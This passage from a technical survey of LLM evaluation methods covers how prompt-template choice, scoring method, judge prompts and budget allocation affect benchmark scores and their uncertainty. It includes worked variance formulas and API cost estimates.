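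The overall rankings agreed fairly well at the largest size. For Qwen on MMLU with 200 questions, Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of templates in two rankings, averaged 0.703, meaning that about 85% of pairs were in the same order in both. Spearman's correlation between the ranks was 0.862. Agreement was weaker elsewhere, with a Spearman correlation of 0.595 for Mistral on MMLU. At 200 questions, Qwen had more stable rankings on MMLU, while Mistral and Phi had more stable rankings on GSM8K, although the paper describes MMLU as the more stable benchmark.

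The winning template changed much more often than these correlations might suggest. With 200 questions, the most frequent winner came first in at most three of the five subsets, or 60%. For Qwen on MMLU, four different templates won, and the most frequent winner came first in two subsets. For Mistral on MMLU, each subset had a different winner. The highest share in the study was 80%, for Mistral on GSM8K with 100 questions, but it fell to 40% with 200. With only five subsets, one different winner changes this share by 20 percentage points, so it is too imprecise to show a trend.

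The paper attributes the changes to templates with similar average scores, since the clearly bad ones stayed near the bottom. A developer may therefore lose little by choosing the wrong one of several good templates. One such test doesn't show that the top-scoring template is better than the other good ones.

They also tried a more cautious way to choose a template. Instead of taking the highest mean over $K$ subsets, it takes the highest lower confidence bound:

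$$\text{LCB}_i = \bar{s}_i - z\,\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{K}},$$

where $\bar{s}_i$ is the template's mean score, $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of its scores across subsets and $z$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose one template averages 72% over four subsets with a standard deviation of 8 points, and another averages 71% with a standard deviation of 2. With $z = 1$, their bounds are 68% and 70%, so the rule picks the second.

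To test the rule, the authors used four subsets to choose a template and scored it on the fifth, rotating through all five. The rule did better than the highest mean in six of the 18 combinations of model, benchmark and subset size, worse in four and the same in eight. The largest gain was for Qwen on GSM8K with 50 questions, where average accuracy rose from 22.8% to 31.2%. The paper states that the rule always matched or improved on the highest mean on GSM8K, but its results include two losses there, of 1.4 and 2.0 points. The average gain over all 18 combinations is about 0.4 points, and it disappears if the largest gain is left out.

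The results are probably mixed partly because four scores are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. The estimate is typically off by about 40%, so the rule may penalise a template whose scores varied more only by chance. Much of the variation also comes from some subsets being harder than others, which affects all the templates and is little help in identifying the reliable ones. The authors used only $z = 1$ and left other values to future work.

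## How should a fixed budget be divided, and what does it cost?

An evaluator can use each model call to try a new question, try a new template or repeat a question-template pair that already has an answer. All three cost about the same, but they reduce different parts of the error in a mean score. The best division therefore depends on how much of the error comes from questions, from templates and from run-to-run noise.

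### The variance of a mean score

Suppose the evaluator draws $N$ questions and $V$ templates at random from large populations and runs every template on every question $R$ times. The result of run $r$ of question $j$ under template $i$ is

$$Y_{ijr} = \mu + q_j + t_i + u_{ij} + e_{ijr}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $q_j$ is how much easier question $j$ is than average, and $t_i$ is how much better template $i$ is than average. The interaction $u_{ij}$ is the extra success or failure of that template on that question, and $e_{ijr}$ is the noise in a single run. All four effects average zero and are independent of one another.

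The mean over all the runs contains the average of $N$ question effects, $V$ template effects, $NV$ interactions and $NVR$ noise terms. Averaging independent effects divides their variance by their number, and the variances of independent parts add up, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar Y) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{template}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{interaction}}}{NV} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}}{NVR}.$$

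In the running example, a single answer has a variance of 0.21. Questions account for 0.16 of it and templates for 0.0009, which is the square of 3 points. Suppose the remaining 0.049 splits into 0.029 for the interaction and 0.02 for run noise.

Adding questions does not reduce the template term, because $N$ does not appear in it. With one template, the standard error of the mean stays above 3 points however many questions the benchmark has. Most evaluators would report a standard error of $\sqrt{0.21/N}$, which shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows, so a larger benchmark narrows their 95% interval around the score of one particular template. That interval would contain the true mean over templates about 90% of the time with 100 questions, 61% with 1,000 and 23% with 10,000.

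Messing found this pattern when he had language models judge pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of model responses. Intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained the average over all his judges and prompts reasonably often with 100 pairs, but only 78% of the time with 2,000 pairs.

### Dividing 2,000 calls

The table applies the formula to a benchmark with many thousands of questions. In all but the last row, every template runs on every chosen question.

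| Plan for about 2,000 calls | Questions | Templates | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One template, three runs per question | 667 | 1 | 3.5 points |
| One template, one run per question | 2,000 | 1 | 3.2 points |
| A few templates | 500 | 4 | 2.4 points |
| Many templates | 100 | 20 | 4.1 points |
| Each question under one of 100 templates | 2,000 | 100 | 1.1 points |

Among the plans with one template, those that repeat questions do worst. A repeat reduces only the run noise, while a new question that uses the same amount of the budget reduces the run noise equally and also reduces the question and interaction terms.

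If every template has to run on every question and $B$ is the number of calls, the best number of templates is approximately

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{B\,\sigma^2_{\text{template}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}},$$

which is 3.4 for 2,000 calls and 10.6 for 20,000. But nothing forces the evaluator to run every combination. When the calls go to $n$ different cells, spread evenly over $N$ questions and $V$ templates, the variance is

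$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{template}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{interaction}}+\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}}{n}.$$

The evaluator can now raise $N$ and $V$ together without making more calls, so the last plan in the table has less than half the error of any other.

That plan is poor for estimating quantiles with PromptEval, which needs several answers per question. An evaluator could instead use 400 questions, each under five of the 100 templates, so that each template would still have 20 answers. This would improve the estimates of question difficulty but raise the standard error of the mean from 1.1 to 2.1 points. The Beta mixture doesn't use difficulties, so an evaluator who plans to fit only that model can keep the 2,000 separate questions. If every chosen template has to run on every chosen question, three or four templates are best for estimating the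 mean, but they would leave the 5% quantile almost unknown under any method.

### Which questions should the score describe?

The conflict between estimating the mean and estimating the quantiles largely disappears if the benchmark has only 400 questions and the evaluator wants the score on only those questions. The question term then drops out because the plan covers every question equally, and the standard error of the mean is 0.6 points.

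Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make this choice of target explicit in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, report AI 800-3 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *New Report* defines benchmark accuracy as a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy as its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for the fact that the benchmark could have contained other questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

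The usual standard error, which is the standard deviation of the question results divided by the square root of the number of questions, is valid for generalized accuracy under a fixed template. It is too large for benchmark accuracy because it includes variation in difficulty across a fixed set of questions. Neither target covers variation across templates, and an evaluator has to decide separately whether to treat the templates as a fixed pool or as a sample from a population.

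The NIST report recommends generalized linear mixed models for estimating generalized accuracy. These are regressions for right and wrong answers that treat some effects, such as question difficulties, as random draws from a distribution. A Rasch model with randomly drawn difficulties is one example. The regression needs more assumptions than a plain average, but it gave narrower intervals on data from 22 language models.

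The fitted model also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST compares two BIG-bench Hard tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. Results varied more between questions on "Penguins in a Table", which consists of word problems about small tables. The models were less consistent on each question in "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. Adding new questions would therefore improve the precision of a generalized score more on the penguin task, while repeating questions would improve the precision of a benchmark score more on Formal Fallacies. An evaluator could add a random effect for templates to the same regression and compare all the sources of variation at once.

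### Using a pilot to plan the main run

The variance formula is useful only if the evaluator knows roughly how large the components are. Messing estimates them from a pilot in a framework he calls Total Evaluation Error. He adapts it from generalizability theory, which psychologists developed to decide how many test items and human raters a study needs. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the features that could reasonably vary in practice, such as questions, templates, judges and temperatures.
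2. Run a small sample of each in every combination, with at least two runs per cell.
3. Fit a mixed model to estimate the variance component of each source.
4. Put the components into the variance formula for many possible designs, and choose the one with the smallest error for the budget.

Messing tested three language models on 200 MMLU questions, using four templates, three temperatures and eight repeats. Differences between questions explained about 80% of the variance of the overall mean. The interaction between questions and models explained another 10.5%, and all the terms involving templates explained 2.7% in total.

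These percentages apply only to his design, not to MMLU in general. The template terms are small partly because he had already averaged over four templates, and the question terms are large because he used only 200 questions. At 85% accuracy, sampling 200 questions causes an error of about 2.5 points. Using one template adds little to that, since its standard deviation was estimated earlier at 0.7 points. With all 14,000 questions, the question error falls to 0.3 points, and a single template would contribute more than five times as much variance as the questions.

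Messing compared three ways to spend the same number of calls. The first ran a single template three times on each question. The second ran a single template once per question, to cover more questions. The third, the guided plan, started with a pilot of 30 questions, added the other 170, and then added more templates when the questions ran out.

The plan with three runs had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the guided plan, mostly because it covered a third as many questions. That alone would multiply the question error by $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7. The single-run plan stopped improving once it had used all 200 questions. The guided plan kept improving, and at the larger budgets its error was about half that of the single-run plan. Both plans had covered every question by then, so the difference presumably came from the extra templates.

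### When judges matter more than templates

The same procedure led to different advice on AILuminate, a benchmark in which other language models judge whether a model's responses are safe. Messing used 141 responses from four models and had three judges rate each one under five wordings of the judging prompt.

Differences in the judges' average strictness explained 43.8% of the variance. Another 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular responses, and 12.4% from prompt wordings that affected the judges differently. The wording had almost no effect common to all the judges, so an evaluator who looked only at each wording's average effect would miss how it shifts individual judges' ratings.

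The usual plan uses one judge and one prompt. Using fewer responses and more judges lowered the projected standard error by 9% at no extra cost. Using three judges and three prompts lowered it by 49% at nine times the cost. Running all the combinations, with eight repeats each, cost 120 times as much as the usual plan and lowered the error by only about another 5%.

### How far to trust the pilot

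Messing's simulations always identified the most useful change to the design when the data followed his default assumptions. In one application, a small pilot also led to broadly the same recommendations as a run eight times as large. Such a pilot is better for finding the largest source of error than for measuring a small one.

Four templates give only a rough estimate of the variance. If template scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 0.7 points measured from four templates is compatible with a true value from 0.4 to 2.6. With ten templates, the range would be 0.5 to 1.3.

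Using too few questions also adds noise to the differences between templates, as in the pilot for comparing two models. With 30 questions and two runs per cell in the running example, this noise has a variance of 0.0013, more than the template variance of 0.0009. The mixed model subtracts the expected noise, but the resulting estimate of template variance is so imprecise that it could easily be zero. An estimate of zero therefore does not show that one template is enough.

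The result also depends on the scale. When Messing refitted the MMLU data on the log-odds scale, the share of the template terms rose from 2.7% to 6.1%, though questions still had the largest share. He stresses that the framework measures reliability, not whether the questions cover the right subject matter or whether the judges are correct.

### When repeats are worth buying

Repeats become useful when the evaluator has run out of new questions and templates, or needs to know how consistent the model is. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, give a rule for choosing the number of repeats, $K$. They run 100 random questions ten times each, then compute the average variance within a question and the variance between the question averages. They consider $K$ large enough when the within-question variance divided by $K$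 is much smaller than the between-question variance.

In the running example, a single run nearly satisfies this rule, because 0.02 is an eighth of 0.16. If both variances were 0.10, five repeats would reduce the ratio to a fifth. Because the rule keeps the template fixed, we can use it to tell when repeats stop helping, but not whether a second template would have helped more.

Repeating a few runs can also show how precise a score is. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) took five recorded runs of each of 880 LiveCodeBench programming tasks. They estimated the average of all 4,400 results from 1,100 runs, using one run of each task and a second run of 220 tasks chosen at random. If the model always gave the same result on a task, one run per task would give the exact average, but the evaluator couldn't know that without repeats. The number of disagreements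 between the paired runs determines how wide the confidence interval has to be.

For 15 of 16 model configurations, the intervals were narrower on average than those from 1,100 runs drawn at random from the 4,400. The median reduction was 30.6%. The estimates were also more accurate, because every task counted equally and random differences in the mix of tasks no longer added error. For agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with software tools, the same kind of interval was narrower in only 6 of 144 comparisons with up to two complete attempts per run. The researchers planned that analysis after they had seen the outcomes.

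The guarantee from Cheng and colleagues applies to any fixed table of right and wrong answers, although they did not vary the templates. An evaluator could replace the five runs with five templates, choose one at random for each question, and add a second template for some questions. The interval would then cover the mean over those five templates, but it would not provide quantiles.

### What the calls cost

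Running every MMLU question with each of 100 templates takes 1.404 million calls, compared with about 28,000 for two single-template evaluations. If each prompt has 200 tokens (the pieces of words that providers charge for), the input is 281 million tokens for all 100 templates and 5.6 million for the two single-template evaluations.

Reasoning models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, and providers charge for these at the higher output price. With 1,000 reasoning tokens per call, the full table needs another 1.4 billion tokens and the smaller budget another 28 million. At \$4 per million input tokens and \$20 per million output tokens, the full table costs

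$$281 \times \$4 + 1{,}404 \times \$20 \approx \$29{,}200,$$

compared with about \$580 for the two-evaluation budget.

Anthropic's *Pricing* listed exactly these prices for Claude Opus 5.5 in autumn 2026. The table adds a much cheaper Anthropic model and two models from OpenAI's published rate card for enterprise customers. The table leaves out the answer, which is only about one token on a multiple-choice question.

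| Model | Input and output price per million tokens | Full table, no reasoning | Two evaluations, no reasoning | Full table, with reasoning | Two evaluations, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | \$0.10, \$0.50 | \$28 | \$0.56 | \$730 | \$15 |
| GPT-6 Sol | \$2, \$10 | \$562 | \$11 | \$14,600 | \$292 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | \$4, \$20 | \$1,123 | \$22 | \$29,200 | \$584 |
| GPT-6 Astra | \$10, \$50 | \$2,808 | \$56 | \$73,000 | \$1,460 |

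For a cheap model without reasoning, the full table costs less than an hour of the evaluator's time, so there is little reason to estimate the scores instead. The saving from estimation matters for expensive models and long answers. A budget of four evaluations, which is safer for estimating the 5% quantile, would cost about \$1,170 with Claude Opus 5.5.

The number of reasoning tokens is the least certain figure in this calculation. OpenAI notes that raising the reasoning effort doesn't change a model's price per token but can increase the number of tokens. At 10,000 tokens per answer, the two-evaluation budget for Claude Opus 5.5 would cost about \$5,600. An evaluator can measure the average number of tokens per answer on a few dozen calls before committing to a plan.

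### Discounts and caching

Anthropic charges half price for requests that can wait in a batch, which would reduce the \$584 to \$292. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at \$5 and \$25 in its Flex tier, half the enterprise rates. Slow batches suit balanced sampling but not Thompson sampling, where each round depends on the answers from the one before.

With prompt caching, the provider stores the processed form of a prompt's opening text and charges less when another prompt begins with the same text. For Claude Opus 5.5, storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and each later use costs 0.05 times that price.

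Caching saves almost nothing when prompts are short and the model's reasoning is long, because input makes up less than 4% of the bill in the example. It matters more when prompts contain solved examples. Suppose these examples and the instruction total 1,000 tokens, and each of MMLU's 57 subjects has its own examples. Each combination of template and subject then begins with different text.

With the two-evaluation budget, about five calls share each opening. The evaluator pays $1.25 + 4 \times 0.05 = 1.45$ times the normal price of that text instead of 5 times, so its cost falls from \$112 to \$33. In the full table, an average of 246 calls share each opening, and the cost falls from about \$5,600 to \$310. With caching, this part of the bill is therefore less than ten times as large for the full table as for the small sample, compared with fifty times without caching.

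Caching saves nothing across different questions if the template puts the question before the instruction and examples, because the prompts then have no common opening. An exact repeat can reuse the whole prompt, but the evaluator still pays full price for each new answer. Since a reasoning model's answers are often long, caching is not a good reason to buy repeats from one.

### Agent tasks

An agent task can cost far more than a multiple-choice question. In a worked example from Anthropic, a one-hour programming session with Claude Opus 5.5 uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens and costs \$0.58, including a charge for running time. That is 28 times the cost of an MMLU call with 1,000 reasoning tokens. Running 50 such tasks under 100 templates each would cost \$2,900. Caching lowers the session's cost to \$0.43, but sessions on Anthropic's managed agent service don't qualify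 for the batch discount.

For agents, the harness (or scaffold) can matter as much as the prompt's wording. A harness is the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and turns its responses into actions. Messing treats different harnesses as different templates. He reanalysed results from 17 models and six harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks. The published intervals reflect only repeated runs of the same tasks, and they did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking. When he also included the uncertainty from the choice of tasks and harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

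Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, examined whether more tasks would make such rankings more reliable. Their measure runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the variance in scores that reflects lasting differences between models. With $n_a$ scaffolds and an unlimited number of tasks, it can rise no higher than

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \sigma^2_{\text{model×scaffold}}/n_a}.$$

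If the interaction between model and scaffold has half the variance of the models themselves, the limit is 0.67 with one scaffold and 0.8 with two. For agents, this interaction plays the same role as the template term that more questions can't remove. The average effect of a scaffold cancels when models share it, as the average effect of a shared template does.

On the benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues studied, adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097. If the aim is to rank models across many kinds of agent work, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Hardy and colleagues project that a better allocation could reduce the cost by up to 83%. Most of the nine benchmarks had only two scaffolds and none had more than three, so the estimates of the scaffold components, and the projections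 that depend on them, are imprecise.

### Writing and checking the templates

A language model can write 100 paraphrases for almost nothing, but someone has to check that they work. Messing excluded a fifth MMLU template, which did not tell the model to answer with a letter. Many responses to it were cut off before they reached an answer, and scoring those as wrong would have raised the share of variance from template terms from 2.7% to 70%.

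An evaluator can catch this kind of fault by running each template on 20 questions and reading the responses that the scoring program can't interpret. For 100 templates, this takes 2,000 calls. At 1,000 reasoning tokens per call, they would cost about \$1 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and \$42 with Claude Opus 5.5. Haiku is enough to find broken layouts, but cut-off responses may occur only with a model that writes longer answers.

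Abbas and colleagues also check evaluations by hand. Reviewers read the records of individual runs. Contributors compare their results with published ones and investigate differences of more than 5%. When a full run is too expensive, they use a random subset, limited to \$100 or to 10–20% of the data. In the Claude Opus 5.5 example, \$100 pays for about 4,800 calls, which is a third of one MMLU evaluation, or 48 answers for each of 100 templates.

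Human time can easily cost more than the calls. If a reviewer earns \$60 an hour and spends ten minutes on each template, 100 templates cost \$1,000. The evaluator should then use fewer templates than the price of the calls alone would suggest. If each template costs $c_t$ and each call costs $c$, and every call uses a new question, the error in the mean is smallest when

$$\frac{V}{n} = \sqrt{\frac{c\,\sigma^2_{\text{template}}}{c_t\,\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}},$$

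where $\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}$ is the sum of the other three components. With the running example's variances, \$10 per template and about 2 cents per call, this gives one template for every 334 calls. A total of \$600 would then pay for about 35 templates and 11,800 calls, with a standard error of 0.7 points.

The work of checking templates can be spread over all the models they are used on. With ten models, each accounts for a tenth of the work, and the best number of templates for a given number of calls is about three times as high as for one model. The evaluator still needs to check a sample of responses from each new model, since a template that worked for earlier models may fail with the next.

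## How far do the template pool and the scoring method decide the result?

Checking templates removes the ones that fail outright, but the evaluator still has to decide which working templates belong in the pool and how to score the answers. Both choices are fixed before estimation, so the published quantile can have zero estimation error and still mislead readers about the model.

### A perfect estimate of the wrong pool

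In a hypothetical pool of 100 templates, 8 score 60%, 12 score 65%, 60 score 70% and 20 score 75%. The evaluator has run every template on every example, so none of these scores are estimates. The table shows the effect of adding templates to this pool.

| Pool | Templates | Mean | 5% quantile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 69.6% | 60% | 70% |
| Plus 100 near-copies of one 70% template | 200 | 69.8% | 65% | 70% |
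| Plus 5 broken templates that score 10% | 105 | 66.8% | 60% | 70% |
| Plus 6 broken templates that score 10% | 106 | 66.2% | 10% | 70% |

The near-copies might differ from the original only in a few spaces. The evaluator learns nothing new from them, but they reduce the share of templates that score 60% from 8% of the pool to 4%, which raises the 5% quantile to 65%. Five broken templates make up just under 5% of the pool and don't change the quantile, but a sixth lowers it to 10%. The median stays at 70% throughout, so it is the safer summary when nobody has checked the pool carefully.

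### Where the templates come from

A grammar such as the one Sclar and colleagues wrote can produce thousands of formats with the same words, and another evaluator can reproduce the pool exactly. But the grammar varies only the layout, and random sampling from it may pick an unusual separator as often as a common one.

Paraphrases written by a language model vary the wording as well. Some are wrong, and a reviewer for Mizrahi and colleagues rejected 10% to 16% of theirs. Others may be too easy. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o reword benchmark questions for *Brittlebench*, and Llama 3.1 8B scored up to 3.2 points higher on the new versions. They suggest that the rewriting may have standardised the language, or that models do better on text written by models. They also cite a study by Sun, Shaib and Wallace in which accuracy consistently fell when people paraphrased the instructions.

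Researchers can check each template they write by hand, but hand-written pools tend to be small, like the ten prompts in *SCORE*. They also reflect the habits of people who know how to prompt a model.

If the 5% quantile is interpreted as the performance a careless user gets, the most suitable template pool would be one taken from real users' prompts. None of the studies of score distributions described so far used such a pool. Users write the instruction and the question together, so an evaluator would have to separate the two before applying the wording to benchmark questions. Romanou and colleagues instead imitate careless users by adding typos. Their default setting gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, which probably produces far more typos than most people make.

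Two pools of the same kind may not be comparable either. *perturber* (2026) describes a software service with fixed definitions of 68 changes that keep a prompt's meaning, so that research groups don't each write their own code for the same change. Small differences in that code make results hard to compare.

### Do two templates ask for the same thing?

Romanou and colleagues say a change preserves a question's meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains the information needed to reach it. They had GPT-5 check 2,400 questions altered in the four riskiest ways, such as deleting short common words, and it found five failures. In one kind of failure, deleting "of" or "to" made a relation between quantities ambiguous. Three experts checked a smaller sample, and GPT-5 agreed with them in 94% of cases.

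That test is too lenient for templates. Leaving out the required answer format doesn't change the correct answer, but a scoring program may then mark good responses wrong, as with the MMLU template that Messing excluded. His rules also keep the reasoning level fixed. The five variants in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) would break his rules. For reasoning questions, one variant asks for only a letter, another asks for step-by-step reasoning, and a third adds three solved examples. The spread in scores among the variants partly measures how much reasoning and examples help.

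Such mistakes are easy to miss. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) test whether models that grade text give the same verdicts when the grading instructions are reworded. They withdrew an earlier version partly because one template reversed the meaning of the answers, which made consistent verdicts look inconsistent.

In the new version, a program checks that both templates in a pair request the same labels, that no label has switched meaning, that the wording fits the task, and that the two are not near-copies. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that these checks can't establish that "factually correct" and "accurate" mean the same thing to a given judge. They did not have an independent person or model review their forty pairs.

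### Weighting templates by use

Counting every template equally is also a choice. If template $i$ accounts for a share $w_i$ of real requests, the weighted distribution is

$$F_w(x) = \sum_{i:\,S_i \le x} w_i.$$

Suppose that, in the original invented pool, the eight templates scoring 60% account for only 2% of requests and the twelve scoring 65% account for another 10%. Weighting templates by their share of requests then raises the 5% quantile from 60% to 65%. If the eight templates scoring 60% instead account for 30% of requests, even the 25% quantile is 60%.

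Weighting also corrects for near-copies, which share the weight of a single wording. An evaluator who uses PromptEval can apply the weights after fitting. With the Beta mixture, drawing templates in proportion to their use is simpler. But the weights are usually unknown, and the best an evaluator can do is report the quantile under several plausible sets of weights. People who write careless prompts may also ask different questions from everyone else, and no weighting of templates can capture that difference.

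### How much of the spread comes from scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from scoring methods that miss correct answers. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Ministral) and GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4o wrote 12 templates that varied the instruction, the answer labels and the way of requesting a response. The multiple-choice benchmarks were ARC-Challenge, GPQA-Diamond and OpenbookQA, and the others were MATH, SimpleQA and NarrativeQA.

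For the multiple-choice benchmarks, the conventional method compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the options. In the alternative method, the model wrote a response and a judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared it with the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under probability scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point.

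The model rankings also became more stable. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from two templates, for the same models under both scoring methods.

| Benchmark | Models | Conventional scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

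With four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so these measurements are coarse. Rankings on GPQA-Diamond still changed a good deal with the judge. Hua and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.90 on that benchmark, but that figure includes the three commercial models, which are probably easy to tell apart from the small open ones.

On MATH, the judge made no difference because the conventional program already simplified expressions and checked whether two answers were mathematically equal. A well-written scoring program can therefore work as well as a judge.

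In the multiple-choice comparison, only the judge-scored runs let the models write an explanation before answering. Some of the extra stability may therefore come from letting the models write freely rather than from the judge.

Individual answers were still less stable than the total scores. When people marked Gemma 2's answers to 50 GPQA questions under all 12 templates, the model was always right or always wrong on only 52% of the questions, compared with 86% on ARC-Challenge. As with local and global variance, the score distribution can be narrow even when the wording affects many answers.

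### Judges have prompts too

Replacing a scoring program with a judge means choosing another template, the judge's instructions, and in the PromptEval experiment on these instructions, that choice could change the ranking. Bellibatlu and colleagues present their benchmark partly as a reply to Hua and colleagues. They gave 25 judges 880 items, each under two wordings. They also repeated the prompts unchanged so they could subtract each judge's ordinary inconsistency.

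Rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, and by 5.7 points when they decided whether a statement was true. Agreement fell by 4.5 points when they chose the better of two responses and by 3.4 when they chose the more relevant of two passages. Neither of these last two losses was clearly above the two-point threshold for a meaningful effect once the analysis accounted for similarities between models from the same company. The losses also differed widely between judges. On coherence, agreement fell by 33.2 points for Llama 3 8B and 6.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

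Results from two other papers differ on how much the wording of a judge's prompt matters. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a different prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, but that prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), Qwen3.5-397B kept 92% of its verdicts on 299 conversations when the output format and the order of reasoning changed. Other judge models agreed with its verdicts only 77% to 90% of the time.

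The judge in *Flaw or Artifact?* had an easier task than most of these because it could see the correct answer. When Hua and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge instead, the mean scores barely changed, but the standard deviation of Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores across templates was 0.5 points, compared with 2.0 points when Gemini judged its own answers.

A lenient judge can also hide real failures. If software has to read the answers, a correct answer in the wrong format is still a failure. Romanou and colleagues split words in the prompts of the programming test HumanEval, and some models reproduced the splits in their code, writing lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)". A judge might recognise the intended logic, but the program doesn't run.

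An evaluator can record separately whether each response is readable and whether its answer is correct. Suppose 98% of responses are readable under one template and 80% under another, and 78% of the readable responses are correct in both cases. The strict scores, which count unreadable responses as wrong, are 76% and 62%, and the whole difference comes from the format. A developer whose software reads the answers needs the strict scores, while someone studying the model's knowledge should use the 78%.

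### Half of the variance, or 3%?

Romanou and colleagues attribute up to half of the variance in a model's performance to meaning-preserving changes. Messing cites this result, but in his own MMLU experiment the template terms explain only 2.7% of the variance. The benchmark can't account for the gap, since Romanou and colleagues also used MMLU and found a share above half.

The two studies divide different variances. Romanou and colleagues start from single answers, scored 0 or 1, and write

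$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y\mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y\mid D)\big],$$

where $D$ is the question and $P$ is the version of the prompt. The left-hand part is variation between questions, and the right-hand part is how much the answers to one question vary across versions. Messing divides the variance of a mean over 200 questions and four templates, and averaging reduces some components much more than others.

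The table shows both approaches applied to the same invented variance components, in squared percentage points. The values for questions, interaction and run noise come from the running example, but the template standard deviation is 0.7 points, as estimated from Messing's MMLU scores.

| Source | Variance of a single answer | Variance of the mean over 200 questions and 4 templates |
|---|---|---|
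| Questions | 1,600 | 8.00 |
| Templates | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Template and question interaction | 290 | 0.36 |
| Run noise | 200 | 0.25 |

Everything except the questions accounts for 23% of the variance of a single answer, which is the share that Romanou and colleagues would report. The template and interaction terms account for 6% of the variance of the mean, which is closer to Messing's measure. Both shares are correct, but only the template row shows how much the whole score changes from one template to another, and it is tiny in this example. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so they describe their share as an upper bound that may include run noise.

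Messing varied the wording of the template, while Romanou and colleagues also damaged or rewrote the questions. The table gives the percentage points lost to the worst change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Padding means extra quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at both ends of the prompt, and added context includes personas and emotional phrases.

| Model | Typos and other word damage | Padding | Added context | Paraphrases |
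|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

For most of these models, paraphrasing lowers the score by less than a point, which is compatible with the 1.4-point range across Messing's four templates. The large drops come mainly from damaged text and, in open models, from padding. GPT-5, an exception, also lost several points from paraphrasing.

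Differences between models explain some of the rest. Prompt changes accounted for roughly half the variance in most of the open models but little more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. Messing's models averaged about 85% on MMLU, so they were probably closer to the commercial models.

Romanou and colleagues also report that a single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. That figure counts any swap, including one between two Llama models that were less than 2 points apart on average. For paraphrases, the average correlation with the original ranking was between 0.84 and 0.89. Swapping two adjacent models once would give 0.94, so the typical change was a few small swaps.

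### Reasoning models and agents

The strongest recent models seem less sensitive to rewording. *CombEval* (2026) presents counting problems in two wordings that a solver has confirmed to be equivalent. Each model's average accuracy was about the same for either wording. For GPT-5.5, the share of problems solved in both wordings was 0.76% lower than the share solved in the original wording. The drop was larger for GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, so again some individual results changed even though the averages barely did.

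Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, found a similar pattern across tasks. They ran nine models on six datasets under 24 configurations and counted an example as consistent only if the answer never changed. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency. On IMDB, where models decide whether a film review is positive, accuracy was 95% to 97%, and 81% to 94% of reviews got consistent answers.

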